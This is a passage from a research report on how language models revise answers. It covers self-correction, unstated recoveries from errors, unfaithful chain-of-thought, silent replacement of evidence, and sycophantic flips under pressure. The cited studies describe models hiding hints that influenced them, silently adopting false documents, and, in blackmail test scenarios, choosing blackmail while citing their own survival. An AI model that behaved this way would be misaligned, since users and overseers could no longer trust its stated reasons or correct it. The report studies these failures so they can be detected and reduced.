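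| No gain from repeated attempts without special training | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Small gains from step-level training | Seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Reflection mostly confirms | Eight open reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters |
| Small gains from training against drift | Three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters |

None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026, though Tsui repeated the main comparison on two commercial models and found a blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Planted-error tests are hard to extend to more models because the experimenter has to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most closed services don't allow.

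The blind spot is the finding least likely to apply to current frontier models, since it nearly disappeared in reasoning models that are already old. Cheng and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro did equally well with and without a wrong draft in its prompt also supports this. It is harder to guess whether reflection still mostly confirms earlier answers. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which by itself would raise the share of reflections that have nothing to correct.

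### Agents that recover on their own

Researchers can study correction in recorded agent runs without planting errors, because the environment shows whether an action worked. Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, and found 1,403 errors (*When to Intervene?*, 2026). Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked every one. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, so this evidence is more recent than most of the above.

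For each error, the researchers recorded up to three moments. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or visibly acts to correct it, and recovery is the first step where the environment shows that the error no longer blocks progress. In one run, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and was back on the airline's site at step 8.

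The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. Of these recoveries, 172 had no visible moment of recognition.

| Tasks | Model | Errors recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop and browser | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% |
| Desktop and browser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% |
| Desktop and browser | Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% |
| Web only | GPT-5 | 32.8% |

GPT-5's figure isn't comparable with the others because GPT-5 worked on different tasks through a different interface. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led the older Claude model on just the tasks where all three desktop models had made errors.

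Agents usually recovered quickly, taking a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest recovery took 78. They typically recognised an error about one step after making it, but fixing it was less predictable, particularly on the web.

Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Runs with partial recovery are at a disadvantage because they must contain at least two errors, but one unresolved error is often enough to make a task fail.

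These results mean that a monitor that interrupts at the first sign of an error will often do so when the agent was about to fix the problem itself. Duan and colleagues argue that this wastes effort, may disrupt a recovery already under way and may deprive the agent of useful experience. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. This difference is weaker evidence for the benefit of experience than it appears, because some types of error are easy to recover from every time. Duan and colleagues didn't run any interventions, so they did not measure whether stepping in too early has these effects.

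The trade-off can be stated simply. Let q be the chance that the agent will recover alone, C the cost of an unnecessary intervention and W the cost of waiting on an error that persists. Ignoring other costs, and assuming that the intervention would work, stepping in is better when

(1 − q)W > qC

On the desktop tasks q averaged 54.8%, so a monitor with no other information should step in only if W is more than about 1.2 times C. At GPT-5's recovery rate on the web tasks, the threshold is about half of C. These averages are a poor guide to a particular error, though. Waiting two steps does little harm if an agent has typed in the wrong box, but a great deal if it is about to pay for 189 desks.

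A monitor would do better with an estimate of q for each error. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that uses the task and up to five steps ending at the error to predict whether the error will persist. About 70% of the errors it predicted would persist did, so about 30% of interventions based on it would have been unnecessary. It also missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that persisted, depending on the model. The predictor outperformed the methods they compared it with, but a system relying on it would still need a limit on how long to wait.

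## Corrections that the written reasoning does not show

Some of the agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered from errors without visibly recognising them, and the recovery could be seen only in the environment. A written derivation usually has no environment to check it against, so the only sign of a hidden recovery may be a correct final answer despite a mistake in the text.

### Four traces that end at 188

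The table uses the desk problem to compare unstated recovery (a right answer after a written error that is never corrected in the text) with three cases that are easy to confuse with it. The correct figures are 36, 204, 234 and 188.

| Case | Leavers | Staff remaining | Staff after hiring | Desks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated recovery | 34 | 204 | 234 | 188 |
| Acknowledged correction | 34, then "no, 15% of 240 is 36" | 204 | 234 | 188 |
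| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 35 | 205 | 235 | 188 |
| Answer recalled from training | 34 | 206 | 236 | 188 |

In the first row, the 204 can't have come from the 34, because 240 minus 34 is 206. The second row has the same figures and a remark that explains the discrepancy. In the third, the model carries its mistake through, but 235 times 0.8 is exactly 188, so the final answer needed no correction. In the fourth, the written figures lead to 189, but the model writes 188 because its training data included the problem and its answer.

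A reader couldn't identify the fourth case from the text alone, because a model that silently recalculated, or one that wrongly rounded 188.8 down, could produce the same line. Changing the number of staff to 260 would help, since the right answer would then be 201 and a memorised 188 would be wrong.

### Sorting recoveries from planted errors

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models. They started with word problems that each model had solved correctly by sound reasoning. They changed one number in a necessary step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They also checked by hand that carrying the altered number forward would give a wrong answer, which rules out the third case in the table.

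Three annotators then sorted the recoveries. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or wrote the correct value straight after the wrong one. They counted it as unfaithful if the right value appeared later with no explanation, or after text that made no sense. So an unannounced recalculation counted as faithful, although the paper's main text describes faithful recovery as explicitly identifying the error. The unfaithful category is close to this report's definition of unstated recovery, which also excludes written recalculations because they correct the error in the text.

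The table gives the results on GSM8K as percentages of all responses. "Stated" stands for the faithful category and "unstated" for the unfaithful one.

| Planted error | GPT-4, stated | GPT-4, unstated | Claude 3 Opus, stated | Claude 3 Opus, unstated | Llama 3 70B, stated | Llama 3 70B, unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number raised by 1 | 50.7 | 28.4 | 2.7 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Number raised by 101 | 81.1 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 | 7.0 | 72.3 |
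| Number changed by 1 to 3 | 51.8 | 26.8 | 3.2 | 66.4 | 1.1 | 41.1 |
| The same, with ten typing errors earlier in the text | 69.2 | 14.3 | 1.4 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 51.5 |
| The same, with an instruction to notice and fix mistakes | 65.2 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 60.9 | 4.2 | 38.4 |

Large errors and typing errors made every model recover more often. GPT-4 mostly did so by stating the correction in its reasoning, while the other two mostly did so without stating it. Telling the models to fix mistakes made all three state corrections more often, but Claude still left most of its corrections unstated.

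With GPT-4, Yee and colleagues also varied the position of the error. Stated recovery was most common (58.1% on GSM8K) when the model could copy the right number from earlier in the text, and least common (12.8%) when the wrong number already appeared twice. But repeating a calculation error made unstated recovery more common on two of the four sets of problems, raising it from 21.4% to 40.9% on one of them.

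Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms, and that whatever raises one lowers the other. The second claim is too strong, because large errors raised both kinds in Llama 3. The first is possible, but a simpler explanation also fits. A model might detect all errors through the same mechanism and separately learn, in training, a tendency to mention them or not. GPT-4 would then differ from Claude 3 Opus mainly in what it writes after detecting an error.

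### Looking for silent corrections in unedited text

Unstated recovery is harder to find when nobody has planted an error. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference. In seven, the model made a calculation error and carried it forward. In six more, it tried to skip intermediate steps, a behavior they compare to unfaithful recovery. But the 74 solutions appear to have wrong final answers, so they couldn't contain a completed recovery.

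Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran a much larger search for restoration errors, where a model makes a mistake in one step and silently corrects it in a later one. Five models without reasoning training each wrote one solution per problem for about 23,000 problems from GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the solutions with correct answers.

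It flagged at most 0.12% of a model's correct solutions on GSM8K, between 0.44% and 2.07% on MATH, and between 0.22% and 2.14% on MMLU. Arcuschin and colleagues do not treat these as real cases. In an appendix, they report that they found no evidence of restoration errors apart from probable contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test problems in training. They add that a better evaluation might find such errors.

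One flagged solution shows how hard such cases are to judge. In the problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o used y for the number in the basket and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, and it reached the right answer. It may have memorized the solution, corrected the error without writing the correction down, or made only a slip in notation in the first equation.

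The evidence for contamination is indirect. The three datasets are older than the models, but the memorised passages that Arcuschin and colleagues quote come from the Putnam mathematics competition, which wasn't part of this search. Contamination also wouldn't make the written reasoning more accurate, because the right answer would have come from memory rather than from the written steps.

The percentages also can't be compared with those from planted errors. Yee and colleagues divided by the number of responses that contained an error, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by the number of correct solutions, most of which presumably contained no error. Suppose that 3 out of 100 correct solutions included a mistake that mattered, and the model silently fixed it in 2 of those 3. Silent repair would be rare overall but would account for two-thirds of the successful recoveries. The search therefore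 gives good evidence that silently repaired mistakes seldom appear in these models' correct solutions, but it doesn't show what the models usually do after making a mistake.

Arcuschin and colleagues found other gaps between text and answer without editing anything. In one Putnam solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and stated the correct general result. Such shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, where manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 flagged cases. Memory can't explain these, because the exam came after the models' training data ended. But the solutions are faulty because they lack an argument, so they don't show a model recovering from an error.

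### What an uncorrected error proves

When the written reasoning contains an uncorrected error but the answer is right, people often infer that the model did not reach the answer through that reasoning. This inference holds only if the step is actually wrong rather than badly worded, the answer depends on it, no later step repairs it, and the model did not get the right answer by luck, for example by rounding 188.8 the wrong way.

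If all of these hold, the model didn't get its answer by following the text exactly as written, but it may still have used parts of the text. In the unstated recovery above, only the 34 is out of place, and the model may well have used the written 204 to reach 234 and the written 234 to reach 188.

A model's response to a planted error doesn't show how it would have reached the answer without the error. The headcount and the percentage are still in the prompt, so a model given 34 instead of 36 can work out 204 directly from them. The same model might have used the 36 if it had been left unchanged.

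Researchers have long tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by planting mistakes in it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) inserted a mistake, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed, since a change suggests that the model was using its reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the result depends heavily on difficulty. When they altered a number in reasoning by Gemma 2 9B, the model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The model apparently needs its written steps only on harder problems.

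Jia and Mu also show that the measured rate of silent recovery depends heavily on how it is defined. They had a judging model classify the same 15,336 recoveries under four different instructions, and the share classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Human annotators agreed most closely with the instruction that produced the highest figure, so silent recovery was probably common in these experiments. But the tested models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu accept that a model can bypass a planted error even if its original text reflected its computation.

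An edited trace may also be unlike anything the model would write. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone. The researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning, which barely changed how often it chose blackmail. They then sampled the model repeatedly at the same point until it wrote a sentence with that meaning itself. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A model may likewise ignore a planted 34 partly because it would never have written 34 there. If so, experiments with planted errors understate how much models rely on their own steps. It is uncertain how far this applies to arithmetic, because the scenarios involved decisions, not calculations.

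Models seem to be bad at detecting edits to their reasoning, though. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, they did only slightly better, and on two of the three tests they usually failed to notice that the second half of the reasoning was missing. This makes it less likely that models recognise a planted error as a test and behave differently for that reason. Edited text still isn't equivalent to their own, because a model can respond differently to unfamiliar text without being able to report the change.

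### Whether models disclose what changed their answer

Researchers can use errors or hints to compare a model's text with the causes of its answer. Hints resemble a revision more closely. A researcher asks the same question with and without a remark such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B with the remark, the remark is probably the cause, and the researcher checks whether the model mentions it.

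Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. According to Jia and Mu's summary, reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Newer results differ between a reasoning model's working text and the answer that the user reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open models and found the hint in the working text in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer text in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The size of the gap is approximate because these figures come from a keyword search, which doesn't distinguish between relying on the hint and merely mentioning it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a hint. In 11.8% of them, the models mentioned the hint in neither the working text nor the answer.

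When a model revises an answer, the answer text matters most, because many users see nothing else or only a summary of the working. Suppose a user says her manager expects 188 desks, and the model changes its answer from 189 to 188. The model could mention the manager in its working but tell the user only that it had rechecked the arithmetic.

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it leaves out something that influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint given with the question, and an experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how that might happen. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned, and pasted the opening sentences after the same question without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose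 the hinted answer. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices about what to write, and the resulting sentences then led to the answer. A reader would not have learned from the text why the reasoning went that way.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines the opposite pattern, in which the answer changes but the reasoning hardly does. Eight models were given questions with a misleading document, under different instructions. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The similarity between its two pieces of reasoning averaged 0.784 in these cases, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

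This evidence is weaker than it looks. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where an explanation for the different decision would be likely to appear. A single sentence rejecting the document could also explain the whole change while barely affecting the score. The result still shows that a reader can't rely on most of the reasoning to find out why the answer changed.

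*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that written reasoning can still help someone who is monitoring a model, even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. One standard test changes the model's input, confirms that the model's behaviour changed, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran this test and others on two related models, DiffusionGemma and Gemma. Monitors did about equally well with both, although DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning.

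### Testing a stated reason

When a model gives a reason for revising an answer, whether the reason is good and whether it caused the revision should be checked separately. The calculation "15% of 240 is 36" justifies changing 34 to 36 whatever happened inside the model, and anyone can verify it. Whether that calculation caused the change matters for predicting what the model will do next time.

The second can be tested by removing the cited cause. Suppose the model changes 189 to 188 and cites a calculator result of 36. An experimenter can repeat the revision from the same draft many times, with and without that result, and compare how often the change occurs:

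effect of the cited cause = (share of runs with the change when it is present) − (share when it is absent)

If the model makes the change in 18 of 20 runs with the calculator's result and 3 of 20 without it, the result influenced the change. If the counts are 18 and 17, the model would usually have made the change anyway. Comparing single runs would be misleading because the model's output varies between runs.

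A change that persists after the calculator's result is removed doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. The model may have used the result when it was available and done the multiplication itself when it wasn't, just as it can work around a damaged step. Removing the result also shortens the prompt, so a fair comparison would replace the result with irrelevant text of similar length, like İşcan's placebo feedback.

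*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes another useful test, which changes the factor the model called decisive in its reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. If a model attributes its new desk total to the plan to hire 30 people, changing the plan to 40 should raise the total from 188 to 196. Giving the model a false calculator result would be a poor test, because the model would be right to reject it.

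A reason the model writes in the middle of its reasoning is harder to remove, because the model may write it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. In the blackmail scenarios, models often wrote that their own survival came first. Removing these statements had almost no effect on the decision, while removing statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. Someone who took the statements about survival at face value would therefore have misidentified the cause of the decision.

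Training can make disclosure more common. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Turpin and colleagues that reduced undetected unfaithful reasoning from 88% to 6%. The same checks would still be necessary, because a model could learn to mention every hint it sees, including hints that did not affect its answer. Removing a cited cause would not reveal that a model had silently replaced its evidence, because this tests only the causes the model cites.

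## Evidence and premises that change without notice

A model can give a sound reason for a revision while starting from different facts. It might change 189 desks to 194, explain correctly that 0.8 times 242 is 193.6, and never mention that the 242 comes from a remembered headcount of 250.

### What counts as silent replacement

A revision is a silent replacement if it meets three conditions. First, it answers the same request as before. Second, at least one claim that supports the new answer relies on evidence or an assumption outside the original information basis, or on ignoring something inside it. Third, this change isn't disclosed in the text.

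Other events can produce the same figure of 194.

| Event | What happens | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The company sends a corrected headcount of 250 and the model recalculates | Check the correction |
| Announced change of assumption | The model writes that it is using a remembered 250 instead of the report's 240 | Reject the 250 |
| Silent replacement | The model uses the remembered 250 and presents the result as a recheck | Very little, without redoing the work |
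| Fabrication | The model invents a headcount of 250 and attributes it to the report | Look in the report and find that it isn't there |

It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether it remembered a figure or invented it. Asking for the headcount many times without the report may help, since a remembered figure should recur and an invented one will probably vary. But a model can also invent the same plausible number repeatedly.

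Silent replacement takes at least four forms:

- The model uses its memory in place of a supplied document, as with the headcount of 250.
- The model adopts a supplied document over its memory and doesn't mention the conflict. It might first answer from memory that 15% of office staff leave each year, then switch to 25% when the user pastes in an article, as if it had never answered otherwise.
- The model alters a premise or its reading of the question. If it decides that the 240 staff already include the 30 new people, it gets 164 desks from the same report.
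- The model treats someone's insistence as evidence. A manager writes that the total must be 200, and the model "rechecks" its work and finds 200.

A model that adopts a document replaces the basis for its answer only if its earlier answer was based on something else. If the model had the document from the start and follows it, the basis has not changed, though the model may still be wrong to omit a conflict it has noticed.

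Many of the relevant experiments compare a model's answers under different conditions and don't ask it to revise anything. They are better evidence of how easily one source displaces another than of how often this happens when a model revises an answer.

### Memory against the document

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested models on several tasks using the same conflicts between context and parametric knowledge. To identify each model's parametric knowledge, they asked each question in several ways and kept only consistent answers. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to a dance party.

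Conflict between the passage and the model's memory had little effect when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When the task required knowledge, conflict lowered scores whichever source the model was supposed to use. GPT-5.2, told to answer only from the passage, scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. Told to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Five smaller open models showed the same general pattern. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the order of the conditions, so telling a model which source to use does not guarantee that it will use only that source.

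Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models usually follow a document or what they learned in training when the two conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how coherent the documents were. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in an existing passage, so the surrounding details still fitted the original answer. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

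The paper puts the gap at 49 points, but it gets that figure by subtracting the rate at which models ignored the document in the 2021 study from the rate at which they followed it in the other. Models in the 2021 study followed the document at most 53% of the time, so the gap in following was at least 43 points. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Jeripity Venkata didn't compare the two kinds of passage on the same questions. The original studies also appeared three years apart and probably used different models.

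The paper's own experiments examine a different influence, how the document is presented to the model. Five models answered 450 factual questions, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. In one condition, the document came with the question. In another, the model first gave its own answer, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also told the model which source to use.

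| Model | Followed the document when it came with the question | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The last column seems to leave out replies that matched neither source. When told to use only the document, every model followed it essentially every time.

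The middle column comes closest to showing revision. A single unsupported sentence usually overturned an answer, though less often for well-known facts. Claude switched on 95.3% of the most obscure questions and 71.7% of the most famous. These switches may not have been silent, because the user had announced the new source and the study did not record whether the models acknowledged their earlier answers.

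How often GPT-5.5 followed the document also depended on how the prompt presented its earlier answer. It did so 98.2% of the time when a single message described that answer, and 84.0% of the time when the answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. A review system that summarises the old answer in a new prompt may therefore make the model more likely to replace it.

### Conflicts that the reader never hears about

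Most of these studies grade a model on the answer it chooses. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether the model told the reader about the conflict. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The experiment used 86 questions, chosen from 150 difficult multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health. Each had a believable wrong answer, and every model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A language model then wrote a confident text supporting the wrong answer, but was not told that the answer was wrong. In one example, a man with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the false text recommends draining the space around his lungs.

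In the first experiment, the models read an article of this kind, chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. Luo and colleagues added questions from two existing collections, ConflictQA and FaithEval, and applied the same 80% rule. Another model judged whether the models pointed out the conflict in their justification and, separately, in the reasoning before it.

The models usually adopted the document's false answer on every set except FaithEval, which uses openly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the responses flagged a conflict, although every prompt contained one. The psychology articles misled the models most often and drew the fewest flags. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts far more often than the other four models.

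The most common failure was silent adoption, in which a model follows the document without registering a conflict. Gemini and Qwen also showed flagged adoption, in which the model points out the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. Luo and colleagues count flagged adoption as a failure too, but it is much less harmful to readers because they can see the disagreement and investigate it.

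Sometimes a model mentioned the conflict in its reasoning but left it out of the justification. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification. The four-sentence limit may have caused some of these omissions, but it can't fully explain them, because Claude had the same limit and flagged far more conflicts in its justification than in its reasoning.

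Every model was more likely to keep the right answer when it flagged the conflict in its justification. This may be because a model that knows a fact well is more likely both to object to a false document and to reject it, so the correlation doesn't show that flagging protects the answer. Requiring models to flag conflicts could therefore make them more open without improving their accuracy.

In the second experiment, the false texts appeared in ordinary requests, such as expanding personal study notes on chest wounds or updating an emergency department's protocol. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Claude refused more often when the stakes were high, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did the task. Only these two models complied less often at high stakes than at low ones.

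As the false texts became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. Models gave the fewest warnings about the errors a reader was least likely to catch. Part of this relationship is unsurprising because the plausibility ratings came from the same five models. A model that can't detect an error will rate the text as plausible and also fail to flag it.

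### Answering a different question

A model can keep all the supplied evidence and still change the question it is answering. In one test, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was yes. The supplied passage agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. When an answer repeated all of this, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, judging the quality of the advice instead of whether the answer matched the reference.

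GPT-4o explained its verdict, so anyone who read the explanation could see the change, but a program that collected only the scores would not have recorded it. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human judges was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample is small and the researchers did not attribute every disagreement to this cause, but the problem matters for revision because many systems use a language model as the checker.

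An altered premise can be harder to spot than a fact recalled from memory. The calculation that gives 164 desks uses only figures from the report, and its arithmetic is correct. A record of premises would expose the change if it included the model's interpretation of the question as well as the numbers. The new interpretation might be better than the old one, but the person who wrote the question could probably say in seconds which one they meant if the model reported the change.

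### Insistence as evidence

An objection can contain evidence. "You multiplied 240 by 0.14" gives the model something to check, while "Are you sure?" adds nothing about desks.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied the second kind in *Are You Sure?*, using their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer, whether or not it was right. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

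Accuracy fell much more with some wordings than others. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 and an appeal to a teacher who disagreed lowered it by 22.8. Models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so their changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 12.8% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. All of these models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

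A newer study, *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026), kept the evidence in the prompt while a user disputed it. It used 770 claims from official US climate assessments, whose authors had rated their confidence in each claim from low to very high. Nineteen open models with up to 32 billion parameters had to give that rating. The prompts contained the claim alone or added, in turn, the evidence, the research gaps and the authors' account of their confidence.

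The table shows how often four models gave the right rating when the user claimed that several researchers disagreed with it.

| Model | Claim only | With the evidence | With research gaps too | With the authors' confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

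Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen resist the user, but Llama and Gemma gave in more often when they also had the evidence and the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that presenting uncertainty without the authors' overall judgement leaves models more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. The models were wrong at least 41% of the time even in the last column, where the text describes the authors' confidence in the same terms as the answer options.

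A model that always answered "High" would outscore most of the table, because that was the right rating for 53.9% of the claims. Without pressure, Mistral scored only 52.9% on the claim alone. The user's message also ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction without being persuaded. The models could answer only with a letter, so they could not disclose a conflict.

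Other models can put the same pressure on a model as people can. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had models answer a question, then showed them how many other models had chosen a different answer, without giving any arguments for it. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched after seeing that three other models had chosen the reverse.

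The experimenter had arranged for the panel to disagree, so the vote count did not indicate which answer was correct, although vote counts are sometimes good evidence, as in self-consistency. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one.

Hu asks whether a system could block only the harmful revisions. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so the system would have to know whether it was right, and models judge this unreliably. The best signals from the models scored between 0.64 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

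The reasons models gave for revising were even less useful. A classifier trained on those reasons scored 0.46, no better than guessing, though it relied on word frequencies, and a reader who could follow the arguments might do better. Of the 452 revisions in that test, 333 abandoned a right answer, so refusing every change would have saved those answers and lost at most 119 corrections. The ratio would be different with a panel that was usually right, but when nobody knows how reliable the panel is, there is a fairly good case for requiring a checkable reason before changing an answer.

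Insistence can also come from inside a document. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, gave models transcripts of 100 sales calls and asked whether each deal was acceptable. In 31 of the calls, the sales representative said the price or installation time would suit the customer when company records showed otherwise. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, accepted between 87% and 97% of those 31 deals.

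In that test, the models treated an interested party's claim as settled. They didn't have the price list or installation policy, so they were not overriding a supplied record. The representative made a false claim in all but four of the deals that failed on price or time. Four is too few for a comparison, so the test can't show that the false claims caused the mistakes.

Giving GPT-4o-mini the records made it less accurate. It identified exactly the right faults in 41% of all 100 calls without the records and 18% with them, because it began reporting faults that didn't exist. Accuracy rose to 85% when the model only extracted the facts and a conventional program compared them with the records. This also prevents prices from being silently replaced during the calculation, since the program can use only the prices it is given, but the model can still extract the wrong facts.

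### When the new answer is true

Suppose the report is out of date and the company really has 250 staff. If the model uses 250 without noting the change, its answer of 194 desks is true, but the revision is still flawed.

The reader relies on the stated basis. She asked for a figure from the report and will present it that way, so a colleague who calculates it from the report will get 188 and suspect a mistake. She will also keep using the headcount of 240 for laptops and parking spaces. She never learns that the report is out of date, which is the most useful thing the model could have told her.

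A result from another basis also doesn't check the first one. If she asked for a recheck of 189 and received 194, she would conclude that the first calculation was five desks too low, when on the report's figures it was one too high. Agreement can mislead her too, as when a remembered 241 happens to give 188. Two sources that give the same total are decent evidence that it is right, but they don't show that anyone has calculated correctly from the report.

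Finally, nobody can audit the change. The remembered 250 is right this time, but a reader who can't see the replacement can't tell whether it is good or bad. Memory is often a poor substitute for a document. On the questions in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models answering from memory were right 40% to 62% of the time.

So the answer can be true even when the revision is faulty. The fault doesn't require intent to deceive, since a model that fails to detect a conflict leaves the reader as uninformed as one that detects it and doesn't report it. The model could fix this by disclosing the conflict in one sentence: "The report gives 240 staff, which needs 188 desks, but I recall 250, which needs 194."

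One objection is that someone who pastes in an article with a factual question may only want the truth, and may not care which source the model uses. In that case, the answer was never supposed to rest on the article alone, so using memory as well doesn't replace anything. But the reader still benefits from knowing when the article and the model's memory disagree, because that affects how confident she should be in the answer. The objection is strongest for low-stakes questions on which the model is known to be reliable.

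The supplied source may also be wrong, and following it can be dangerous. A model shouldn't copy the wrong treatment for a stab wound into a hospital protocol just because the user supplied it. This danger is a good reason to depart from the source, but it doesn't justify hiding the departure. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error openly, which protects the patient, and so the hospital learns that its document is wrong.

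A more serious objection to disclosure is that notes take time to read and some will be mistaken. Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally reported conflicts with texts written to support the correct answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents contain a real conflict and a model flags a third of them, or about seven. If it also flagged 2% of the others, it would produce about 20 false warnings. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would then be wrong, and readers would soon learn to ignore them.

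That is a reason to limit disclosure to changes that affect the conclusion or something the reader is likely to act on. A model should disclose a change to the headcount, but it doesn't need to mention that it remembers a different spelling of the company's street.

### Tracing each claim to its source

Asking a model what it relied on won't reliably reveal a replacement, so a test has to work from the claims themselves:

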